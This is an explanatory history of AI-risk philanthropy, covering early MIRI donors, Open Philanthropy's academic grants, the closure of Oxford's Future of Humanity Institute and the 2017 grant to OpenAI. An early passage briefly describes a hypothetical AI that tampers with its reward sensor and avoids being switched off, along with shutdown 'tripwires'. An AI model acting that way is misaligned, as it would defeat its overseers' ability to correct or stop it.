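# How AI risk philanthropy moved from academic research toward AI companies and government policy

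## The first donors and the claim that AI risk funding changed direction

AI risk philanthropy is private giving meant to reduce catastrophic or extinction-level harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It began around 2000, when a few individuals began supporting one small institute in the United States. Since then, donors have paid for university research, put money into AI companies, built up policy institutes and spent on elections. Whether this is a change of direction depends largely on where the field started.

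*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a short survey by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes the worry behind the giving. GiveWell's staff thought it plausible that people would, some time this century, build systems able to do most or all of the mental work that humans do. Someone might use such systems as weapons or for social control. A very capable system might also cause an accident by doing exactly what its programmers wrote down. If they had specified its goal badly, it could take resources that humans need. Researchers call the task of giving AI systems objectives that fit human values the value alignment problem.

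Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's two founders, later explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why testing might miss the fault. He imagined a system that learns by maximising a numerical reward. With enough skill and access to the world, it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and avoid being switched off for as long as possible. A weaker version would never find this trick, so it would look safe in every trial.

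The oldest organisation devoted to AI risk is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. From 2006 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It sold the conference in December 2012, took its present name the next month, and turned to mathematical research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford to study threats to human existence, including AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) came later and combines research with outreach. Its co-founders include the MIT professor Max Tegmark and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn.

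Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, grew out of GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Many of the people at these organisations belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers.

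### Who paid before 2015

The Singularity Institute began accepting donations in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status. Its most important early backer was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06. Five years later the institute still depended heavily on him. Its staff told GiveWell (2011) in a February interview that expenses were around $500,000 a year and that income over the past year had been $500,000 to $700,000. Thiel had given $250,000 of that income, between a third and a half. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000. Visiting fellows received room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month.

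*SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, also found that Thiel and a few other big donors accounted for most of the revenue in the earlier years. The institute's budget was small enough that even small losses mattered. In November 2009 an intern discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, nearly a quarter of a year's spending.

Tallinn was the other major donor. In the winter of 2010–11, he and Edwin Evans, a technology entrepreneur, matched donations up to $125,000. Tallinn gave some of his reasons in an exchange with Karnofsky published by GiveWell (2011). He valued the Singularity Summit as a place to spread the ideas, and he hoped for practical tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour strayed from what its builders expected. He conceded that such tools were hard to value so far ahead of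 any need for them.

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a running list of donors, shows lifetime gifts of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 from Tallinn, whose total includes gifts made after 2015. In August 2015 GiveWell estimated the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. MIRI spent more than that in 2015, $1.65 million, but the two institutions, the oldest in the field, probably spent less than $3 million a year between them.

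### A turn away from academia?

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff treat 2015 as the turning point. Elon Musk gave $10 million to FLI that year and helped found OpenAI, and the new money far exceeded everything earlier donors had given. They say influence then passed from the circle around MIRI to people from effective altruism, above all Karnofsky and two AI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Campos and Schiff describe this as a shift, backed by major donors, away from the original views of MIRI and FHI, which they call more closely linked to the academic field of AI, and toward influence through industry and policymaking. Open Philanthropy became the main grantmaker and had given $330 million to the field by 2023.

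The evidence for the move toward companies and policy is good. The evidence that the sector started out close to academic AI is much weaker, and Campos and Schiff themselves report some evidence against it. They trace the early ideas to transhumanist mailing lists and to LessWrong, a shared blog that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. They say MIRI first set out to speed up the arrival of human-level AI and only began to work against its dangers in 2005. They also report the criticism that only a minority of people at either MIRI or FHI had a background in technical AI research.

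Open Philanthropy's staff reached a similar view when they reviewed MIRI in 2016, writing that the institute was "not a part of mainstream academia". They found that, apart from one recent hire, its staff had very little hands-on experience of machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. They struggled to find academics who could judge MIRI's work, and for one paper they could recruit only one outside reviewer. Karnofsky wrote the same year that he saw "fairly little intersection" between the staff of all the organisations focused on AI risk and people with substantial experience of mainstream AI research.

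FHI supports Campos and Schiff's claim better, since it was part of Oxford. But it was not part of the field of AI, and Bostrom is a philosopher. Perhaps they meant only that the early work was theoretical in style, which is true.

In Campos and Schiff's own history, academia also arrived late. They credit the newcomers' empirical research, particularly *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Amodei, Christiano and others, with bringing safety work into mainstream academia. If that is right, the newcomers brought academic AI into the field and can hardly have been leaving it behind.

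Links with AI companies also began before 2015. Yudkowsky had introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. DeepMind, founded in 2010, was the first company with the declared aim of building human-level AI. It is now part of Google and is one of the leading labs. In this field, a "lab" is any organisation that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

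A more exact sequence starts with independent theorists. In 2015 donors added mainstream academics, when FLI regranted Musk's money to researchers. Companies and government followed from about 2017, the year of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Donors kept funding the earlier kinds of recipients as they added new ones, as MIRI's accounts show. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 and then $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) lists another $2.65 million over two years, and Timelines Wiki records $7.7 million over two years in 2020. By MIRI's count, Open Philanthropy has given it $15.9 million in all, almost ten times what Thiel gave, and all of it came after the supposed turn away from MIRI's outlook.

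MIRI has since moved from research to public campaigning, and it still draws donors. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that the appeal raised $3.4 million including matched gifts, well short of the $6 million goal but the best result in MIRI's history. However, MIRI lost its central position after 2015. MIRI's $15.9 million is only about a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy had spent on the field by 2023.

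### How a critic became a funder

The new money mostly went elsewhere, in large part because Karnofsky changed his mind. Open Philanthropy deliberately gives great weight to the judgement of a few senior people, and on AI it relied on his.

He first came across MIRI's ideas in 2007. In a 2010 GiveWell post, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He also wrote that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was not a strong opportunity for a donor.

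In May 2012 Karnofsky went further in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, attacking the institute's central plan to work out a theory of "Friendly" goals and then build, or help others build, an all-powerful AI with those goals. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on such an AI, even if the institute had a formal argument that its design was safe and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. The argument might contain an error, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI's picture of the world might have a flaw that showed only later. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

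His other main objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer design. An AI of the kind it discussed would calculate which action best achieves some aim. An "agent" then carries out that action, while a "tool" displays the result and leaves the decision to a person, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software worked as a tool and that advanced AI probably could too, which would make much of the theory of Friendliness unnecessary. He also saw several signs that the institute was ineffective, and he concluded that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than giving it. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

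These arguments rested on an inference about experts, which Karnofsky explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had assumed that any important subject has qualified experts, and that if AI researchers ignored MIRI, they must have strong counterarguments. He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more of them. Most were uninterested or feared looking unserious. Karnofsky thought the message of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* was very close to MIRI's, and he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it won wide praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his own distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced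 him that the strong counterarguments he had assumed did not exist.

Technical progress had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, made it look easier to build an agent than a tool. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, produced systems whose workings were very hard to understand, whereas the safe tool envisaged in 2012 had depended on people understanding them. By September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) described himself in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* as having gone from sceptic to advocate. He now thought that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks.

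This is Karnofsky's own account of his reasons, though his posts from 2010 and 2012 support what he says about his starting point. The evidence that moved him was the reception of one book and one conference. That can show that experts had no ready answer to the argument, but it falls short of showing that the danger is real. Karnofsky knew this, and in 2016 he listed among his reservations the risk that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community formed an echo chamber.

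He had changed his mind about the problem much more than about the institute. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review was unusually thorough for a grant of half a million dollars. Its staff asked four technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano, and eight outside academics to assess five of MIRI's recent results. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. With one exception, the reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the whole output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because there was too little time for discussion. The verdict was less settled than the graduate student comparison suggests, because Christiano, who had thought about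 the subject longest, was also the most favourable.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year and gave it $500,000 instead. Part of its reasoning concerned counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a grant and what would happen without it. MIRI's research was too unusual to attract much money from traditional sources, and most of its staff would not otherwise have been doing safety work at top labs. MIRI (2016) announced the award as the largest grant in its history.

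In the review, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they had an intuition that research on AI risk works best when it is closely coupled with cutting-edge machine learning. That sentence did more than any other in the review to set the direction of later giving, though the staff offered no study to support it. The intuition fitted two beliefs that Open Philanthropy's circle held and MIRI did not, which Campos and Schiff describe as a belief that the technical problem was tractable and an expectation that AI would improve gradually. If AI leaps from harmless to overwhelming, only theory prepared in advance can help, but if it improves gradually, researchers can study each generation of models and apply the lessons to the next. To do that, they need access to the models, or at least colleagues who build them.

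Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's theoretical agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if such AI arrived that soon and came from deep learning.

Karnofsky asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, seeking out sceptics among them, and talked to 25. For 2016, he proposed to fund academic centres, open calls for research proposals, workshops and fellowships. Much of this was field-building, which means funding intended to increase the number of people and institutions working on a problem, whatever each project yields. He also wanted independent analysis of how governments might respond, but he thought that regulating AI at that point would probably be unhelpful or even harmful. Above all, he wanted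 top AI researchers to lead the work on the risks. Their fields gave them little incentive to do so, and grants were one way to provide it.

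## Grants to university researchers

The shortage of AI researchers working on these risks was partly self-perpetuating. A doctoral student needs a professor willing to supervise the topic, a professor needs students and money to work on it, and both need somewhere to present their results. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about his work at Open Philanthropy, Dewey (2017) called this a puzzle of "chickens and eggs" and thought a donor's money could help directly.

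A funder usually starts with a call for proposals, a public notice of the research it wants and the money it has. Researchers send in outlines. Specialists read them and invite the best applicants to write full proposals, and a panel picks the winners. The university receives each grant and keeps part of it as overhead, a charge for buildings and administration. Dewey said the rest often pays for part of a professor's time and much of several students' time. The students publish their research, which in machine learning they do mainly at conferences, and some later supervise students of their own.

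Dewey defended this approach by arguing that funders cannot rerun the long-term future to learn which grants helped, but they can at least track whether a field is growing. He admitted that growth might be the wrong aim. Counting researchers also does not show whether any of their work makes AI safer, a weakness of field-building in general.

### FLI's 2015 competition

FLI ran the first formal grant competition in AI safety. Musk announced his $10 million gift soon after the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. FLI set aside about $6 million of it for a first round and kept the other $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and on 1 July FLI named 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

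The extra million came from Open Philanthropy. Howie Lempel, a programme officer, read the first-round applications with help from Amodei and concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. In May Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its staff then sat in on the panel's meeting in late June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to pay for every proposal the panel ranked among the strongest. The top-up also worked around a condition on Musk's money, which had to be paid out in equal parts over three years. If the panel picked any one-year or two-year projects, some of the later money would have no projects to fund.

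Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains how staff assessed the grant's counterfactual impact. They thought the additional projects were very unlikely to get funding from the competition without the grant, but that some were fairly likely to find it elsewhere. They made the grant anyway, partly because a rejection might permanently discourage a talented researcher from working on AI safety, which is plausible but very hard to check.

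Three of the winning teams, including groups at Berkeley and Oxford, worked on systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State studied how a system could detect a situation its designers had not anticipated. Other grants funded work on the economics of AI and human control of autonomous weapons, a policy centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge, and a MIRI researcher. The average award was a little under $200,000 for up to three years.

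Staff at Open Philanthropy saw this as the first grant programme aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. That is fair, but older institutions also benefited. Sandberg (2024) wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, a quarter of the total. Dewey had helped run the competition while working at FHI, a connection that Open Philanthropy disclosed. Its staff thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor existing safety organisations.

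The same Open Philanthropy staff also recorded the competition's faults. FLI capped overhead at 15%, and some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities. FLI also told finalists, on the advice of first-round reviewers, that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, so finalists faced a long application for a small sum. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Staff suspected that this helped to explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners, but they had no opportunity to ask the people who left.

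If the suspicion was right, the competition lost the applicants it most needed, specialists in deep learning, which became the basis of all the leading AI systems. They were probably also the academics with the least use for $100,000. Open Philanthropy concluded that next time, people from the field should check the letters to applicants before they go out.

Open Philanthropy also learned the difficulty of relying on FLI to help judge the grant competition while FLI was asking it for funding. FLI had polled its reviewers and passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied.

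### Centres, students and expert judges

Karnofsky's 2016 plan kept the expert panel. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would have stayed out of the 2015 competition if its own nontechnical staff had had to choose the winners. He also consulted AI researchers in 25 conversations, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the risks, and most seemed to support the plan in general terms. These conversations probably overstate support among AI researchers, since a few well-known people whom he suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk to him.

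Karnofsky saw few projects ready for funding, so Open Philanthropy spent much of 2016 creating one. In August, it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell (Open Philanthropy, 2016). Open Philanthropy's staff knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks that worried them. Russell brought in colleagues from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. Their likely topics included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. Open Philanthropy's staff were also studying how earlier donors had built fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very commonly included new academic centres.

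Open Philanthropy had a stronger case that its money would make a difference here than it had in 2015. Russell had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US military's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. He had already committed most of this, or soon would, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He thought the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy was offering $1.1 million a year. Its staff estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers.

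Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2019) records a further $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2021) records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years. Together with the earlier grant, these total $17.7 million. The renewal provided about $2.4 million a year, only a third of what Russell had said he could eventually use.

Another large grant went to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal. Because Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, this partly filled the gap left by FLI's competition. Dewey described the approach in these years as personal and hands-on. He gave some professors small planning grants and spent time discussing their interests with them, because the problems he cared about were "a little bit unusual" and hard to explain in a public call. He also invited grantees and possible grantees to a workshop, asked them to give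 talks on alignment, and was pleased by how quickly they took to it.

Dewey had the highest hopes for students, who could explore the subject before settling into another one. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), the organization chose its first AI Fellows in May 2018, picking seven doctoral students from more than 180 applicants at a cost of about $1,245,000 over five years. The fellows could choose their own research. Aditi Raghunathan of Stanford wanted to make machine learning provably reliable. Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon had used his research to create the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker. Chris Maddison of Oxford was already working at DeepMind.

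The second class was slightly larger than the first and cost nearly twice as much, with eight fellows and $2,325,000 in funding (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2019). Open Philanthropy chose ten students from more than 380 applicants in 2020 and only four from 397 in 2021. Eleven more in 2022 brought the five classes to 40 students and about $8.7 million. Some of the increase in applications surely reflected growing interest in AI risk, but a fellowship with five years of support would attract doctoral students whatever its theme.

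Even MIRI's funding came to depend partly on an outside academic standard. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains why the institute received a larger grant in October 2017, sooner than planned. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had very positively reviewed "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy's staff had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic. They remained sceptical because of most of their advisers' opinions and arguments, but now thought that MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. They had also made more grants in the field and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. The grant averaged $1.25 million a year and was intended to cover about half of MIRI's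 budget.

### Computing, pay and access

When donors began making these grants, a university was still a good place to do AI research. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), Stella Biderman, who leads the non-profit lab EleutherAI, recalled celebrated papers based on a model that somebody had trained on a laptop at a conference. Training costs then rose quickly. According to the article, OpenAI spent $4.6 million to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and by early 2025 it had spent over $100 million on its latest model. An estimate for Google's Gemini was $191 million, more than ten times the Berkeley centre's three grants combined.

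The gap between companies and universities shows in the models they build. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) cites figures from Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson showing that in 2021 companies' models were on average 29 times larger than those of academic institutions. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network, which gives a rough idea of the computing power behind it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies produced 90% of notable new models by 2024. Public money did not close the gap. The US government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research, no more than Google spent on DeepMind.

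Higher pay drew AI researchers into industry. About 20% of new AI PhDs went into industry two decades ago, and around 70% do now. The number of AI faculty has barely risen since 2006, while industry jobs have grown eightfold. The Open Phil AI Fellowship paid a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees (Bergal, 2021). Biderman's employees tripled or quadrupled their pay when companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hired them away, and the very top researchers could earn seven figures.

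When a grant-funded researcher leaves for an AI company, how much this hurts the donor's goals depends on the purpose of the grant. A donor who wants more people working on AI risk may be pleased when a student learns about the subject at Stanford and then joins a company, but one who wants research that companies do not control loses the work the grant was meant to fund.

Researchers also need access to models, which money alone does not secure. OpenAI released GPT-3 without publishing its source code, and Biderman objected that a model's developers should not decide who may study it. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers who built an open alternative. Open Philanthropy and others later supported it, but with a budget of under $3 million, it stopped trying to build the largest open models.

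Some safety research still suits universities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) singles out interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Researchers can improve its techniques on smaller models and publish the results, as academic careers require. Universities may also offer some independence from companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that such papers are also more insular and rely more heavily on recent work. The companies that fund them hold the data, the computing power and much of the skilled workforce, so they have considerable influence over which questions researchers study.

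AI risk donors never gave enough to change this by themselves. In 2018 the financier Stephen Schwarzman gave MIT $350 million for a college of computing. That gift, which was not specifically for work on catastrophic risk, was larger than everything Open Philanthropy had given to the AI risk field by 2023.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford eventually received more money than it could spend. It started in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had just given the university more than £70 million. FHI was short of money in its early years, so its researchers took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Open Philanthropy then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg, who worked there almost from the beginning, writes that the donation behind the second grant was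 then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. Much of it went unspent because the faculty could process few new hires and, from 2020, refused to let the institute recruit or raise funds.

Sandberg describes FHI's final years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator invented a unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. FHI's AI governance team, by then its largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

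*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, for which Ough interviewed many former staff, gives a less flattering picture. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Most of its offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

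Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, thought the faculty judged success by well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. Philanthropy seems to have widened this gap. When FHI depended on ordinary research grants, it had to produce work that other academics recognised, which was one of the few things it had in common with the faculty. Unrestricted donations removed that pressure.

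In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email in which he used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its farewell statement.

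The university told Bostrom that it was closing FHI because of a lack of operational capacity to manage it, and that the email had played no part. Oxford was vaguer in public, saying that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research and had decided to close FHI "after such consideration". It also recognised the institute's important contribution to the field.

The dates support Oxford in one respect, because the hiring freeze came more than two years before the email surfaced. The scandal therefore cannot have started the decline, although it may have made a rescue harder. Nearly all the evidence about who was at fault comes from FHI's own people, because Oxford has explained little. Some of them also blame the institute, so bureaucratic malice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ough also points out that the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventionally academic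 group in the same faculty, was still open when FHI closed.

Donors learned that a university can accept a grant and then be unable or unwilling to use it to create jobs. Some of the movement away from academia therefore began inside universities, with researchers who left and continued their work elsewhere.

### Academic grants since 2025

Donors still funded academics. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, more than five times the sum FLI's winners had shared. *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered funding that ranged from seed money for new organisations to quick grants for API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's model over the internet. Credits make it easier for researchers to get access to models, but the money for them goes to the companies. Academics also had to compete with independent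 groups, which could apply too.

After changing its name, Coefficient Giving also invited proposals on AI governance, listing "more traditional academic work" alongside policy reports and legal analysis. Some money reaches universities through intermediaries. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on to academics and independent researchers. Its *Grantmaking* notice says it considers only people nominated by established experts, because it lacks the staff to assess more. Nomination is quick but favours researchers who already know such experts.

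The other main programme is AI Safety Science, which Schmidt Sciences launched in February 2025. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded the philanthropy with his wife, Wendy. The first researchers it announced included Bengio, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. By the time Schmidt Sciences joined the Alignment Project, another research funding effort, it had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects, an average of roughly $370,000 each.

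In 2026 Schmidt Sciences offered grants in two tiers, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million, with a deadline in May. According to Oregon State University's notice to staff, *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, one aim was to explain why current safety training still leaves models with goals that fail under pressure or in unfamiliar conditions. Smaller awards continue, including $300,000 to Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington to study whether language models reason towards conclusions they favour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). By comparison, finalists in 2015 had heard that they should ask for less than $100,000.

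AI companies now help fund university research on AI risk. The AI Safety Fund has more than $10 million from developers and philanthropic partners. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects at Morgan State University, the University of Illinois and the University of Toronto. Several of the funded projects test whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks or other dangerous tasks. Outsiders are well placed to run such tests, but some of their funders make the products being tested.

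University procedure remains slow. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) told staff about a Coefficient Giving programme for building capacity in the field and said that the funder makes most decisions within three months. But before applying, researchers had to notify the university's foundation office and file an intake form by an internal deadline.

Academics have given philanthropy mixed reviews. Francesca Rossi, who won a grant in 2015 and was then president of the main international AI conference, said that FLI's programme filled a gap in international funding because it combined safety with several disciplines. Kumar quoted her in the press release announcing the winners, where praise from a grantee is to be expected. Russell's position in 2016 is better evidence of a gap, since he had no plans to announce a centre without a new donor.

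Lucy Bernholz, who directs Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that "for the most part, philanthropy is doing the wrong thing right now". She wanted foundations to pay for safety testing instead of pressing charities to adopt AI tools. Her criticism applies much more to large general foundations than to Open Philanthropy or Schmidt Sciences, which were already funding safety research. Mark Greaves, who runs AI grants at Schmidt Sciences, remembered the field of ten years earlier as "kind of sleepy", with room for donors to move it forward. By 2025 he saw part of his job as helping scholars use the tools companies had built.

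## A grant that bought a seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, a research lab in San Francisco that was then a charity. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. It was more than five times the size of the grant to Russell's centre at Berkeley seven months earlier, and by far the largest Open Philanthropy had made on AI risk up to then. People in the field have argued about it ever since.

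### The billion dollars that OpenAI announced

Musk, the start-up investor Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI in late 2015. They wanted its researchers to be free of any need to make money. OpenAI applied for charitable status the next year and told the US tax authorities that it did not plan "to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

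The founders announced that donors had committed $1 billion, including Musk, Altman, Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud computing business. Musk proposed the figure. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them in an email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He offered to cover whatever the others did not provide. OpenAI (2024) published the email in March 2024, after Musk sued.

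Most of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI never arrived, though Campos and Schiff treat it as money donated. In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) put its total cash donations at $137 million, about 14% of the pledge, with less than a third of that cash from Musk. Technology companies also gave credits and discounts for cloud computing, worth at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google and $1.8 million from Amazon. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* support the cash figure. They show contributions of $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018 and $33.6 million in 2019, which comes to $130.5 million, and only small sums after that.

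At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on how much he had actually given, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts the figure at $38 million. That was more than the $30 million over five years that Altman originally asked him for, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but a tiny part of what Musk later offered to guarantee. The jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose (Fortune, 2026).

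Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was large relative to the money OpenAI actually had, though it looks small next to a billion dollars.

### The case for the grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy's staff responded with a broader proposal, which they explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it saw fit. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy took no equity, since OpenAI was a charity and had none to sell.

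The staff thought the money would probably do some good on its own, but they said the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He would argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, careful study of the policy problems AI might raise, and good basic research. The staff also hoped to bring OpenAI closer to groups such as FHI.

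They argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, work on its risks would matter far more than otherwise, and OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important. It would have "far more influence over how things play out" than organisations that worked only on reducing risk and did not push the technology forward. Frontier labs could also make safety research respectable, offer careers in it, and shape the policy debate when governments began to pay attention. Only OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly such labs, though Vicarious, a more secretive company, was a possible third. DeepMind already belonged to Google and had little need of a donor.

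The staff added that nobody could plan well ten or more years ahead. A close relationship with a leading lab would help Open Philanthropy respond to many possible futures, while a grant for one line of research would help in only a few. They were willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect.

Open Philanthropy's forecast about OpenAI was very good. It picked OpenAI as one of the two organisations likely to matter most in early 2017, when OpenAI had no product and almost no savings. Its argument that OpenAI's importance would give Open Philanthropy influence was much weaker. A lab that becomes powerful attracts richer backers and needs its early donors less, so a donor's influence is likely to be greatest while the lab is still small. The staff did not discuss this, or the possibility that their money would speed up the technology they were worried about. They said it would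 be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate their full thinking, so they may have considered both.

Open Philanthropy's staff had already disagreed with OpenAI once, over its emphasis at launch on distributing AI as widely as possible. They thought this might reduce the risk from AI, but might also increase it if it later became important to keep some discoveries from people who would misuse them. OpenAI had since said it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and the staff no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

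The write-up ends with a disclosure that Amodei and Christiano, two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, were researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

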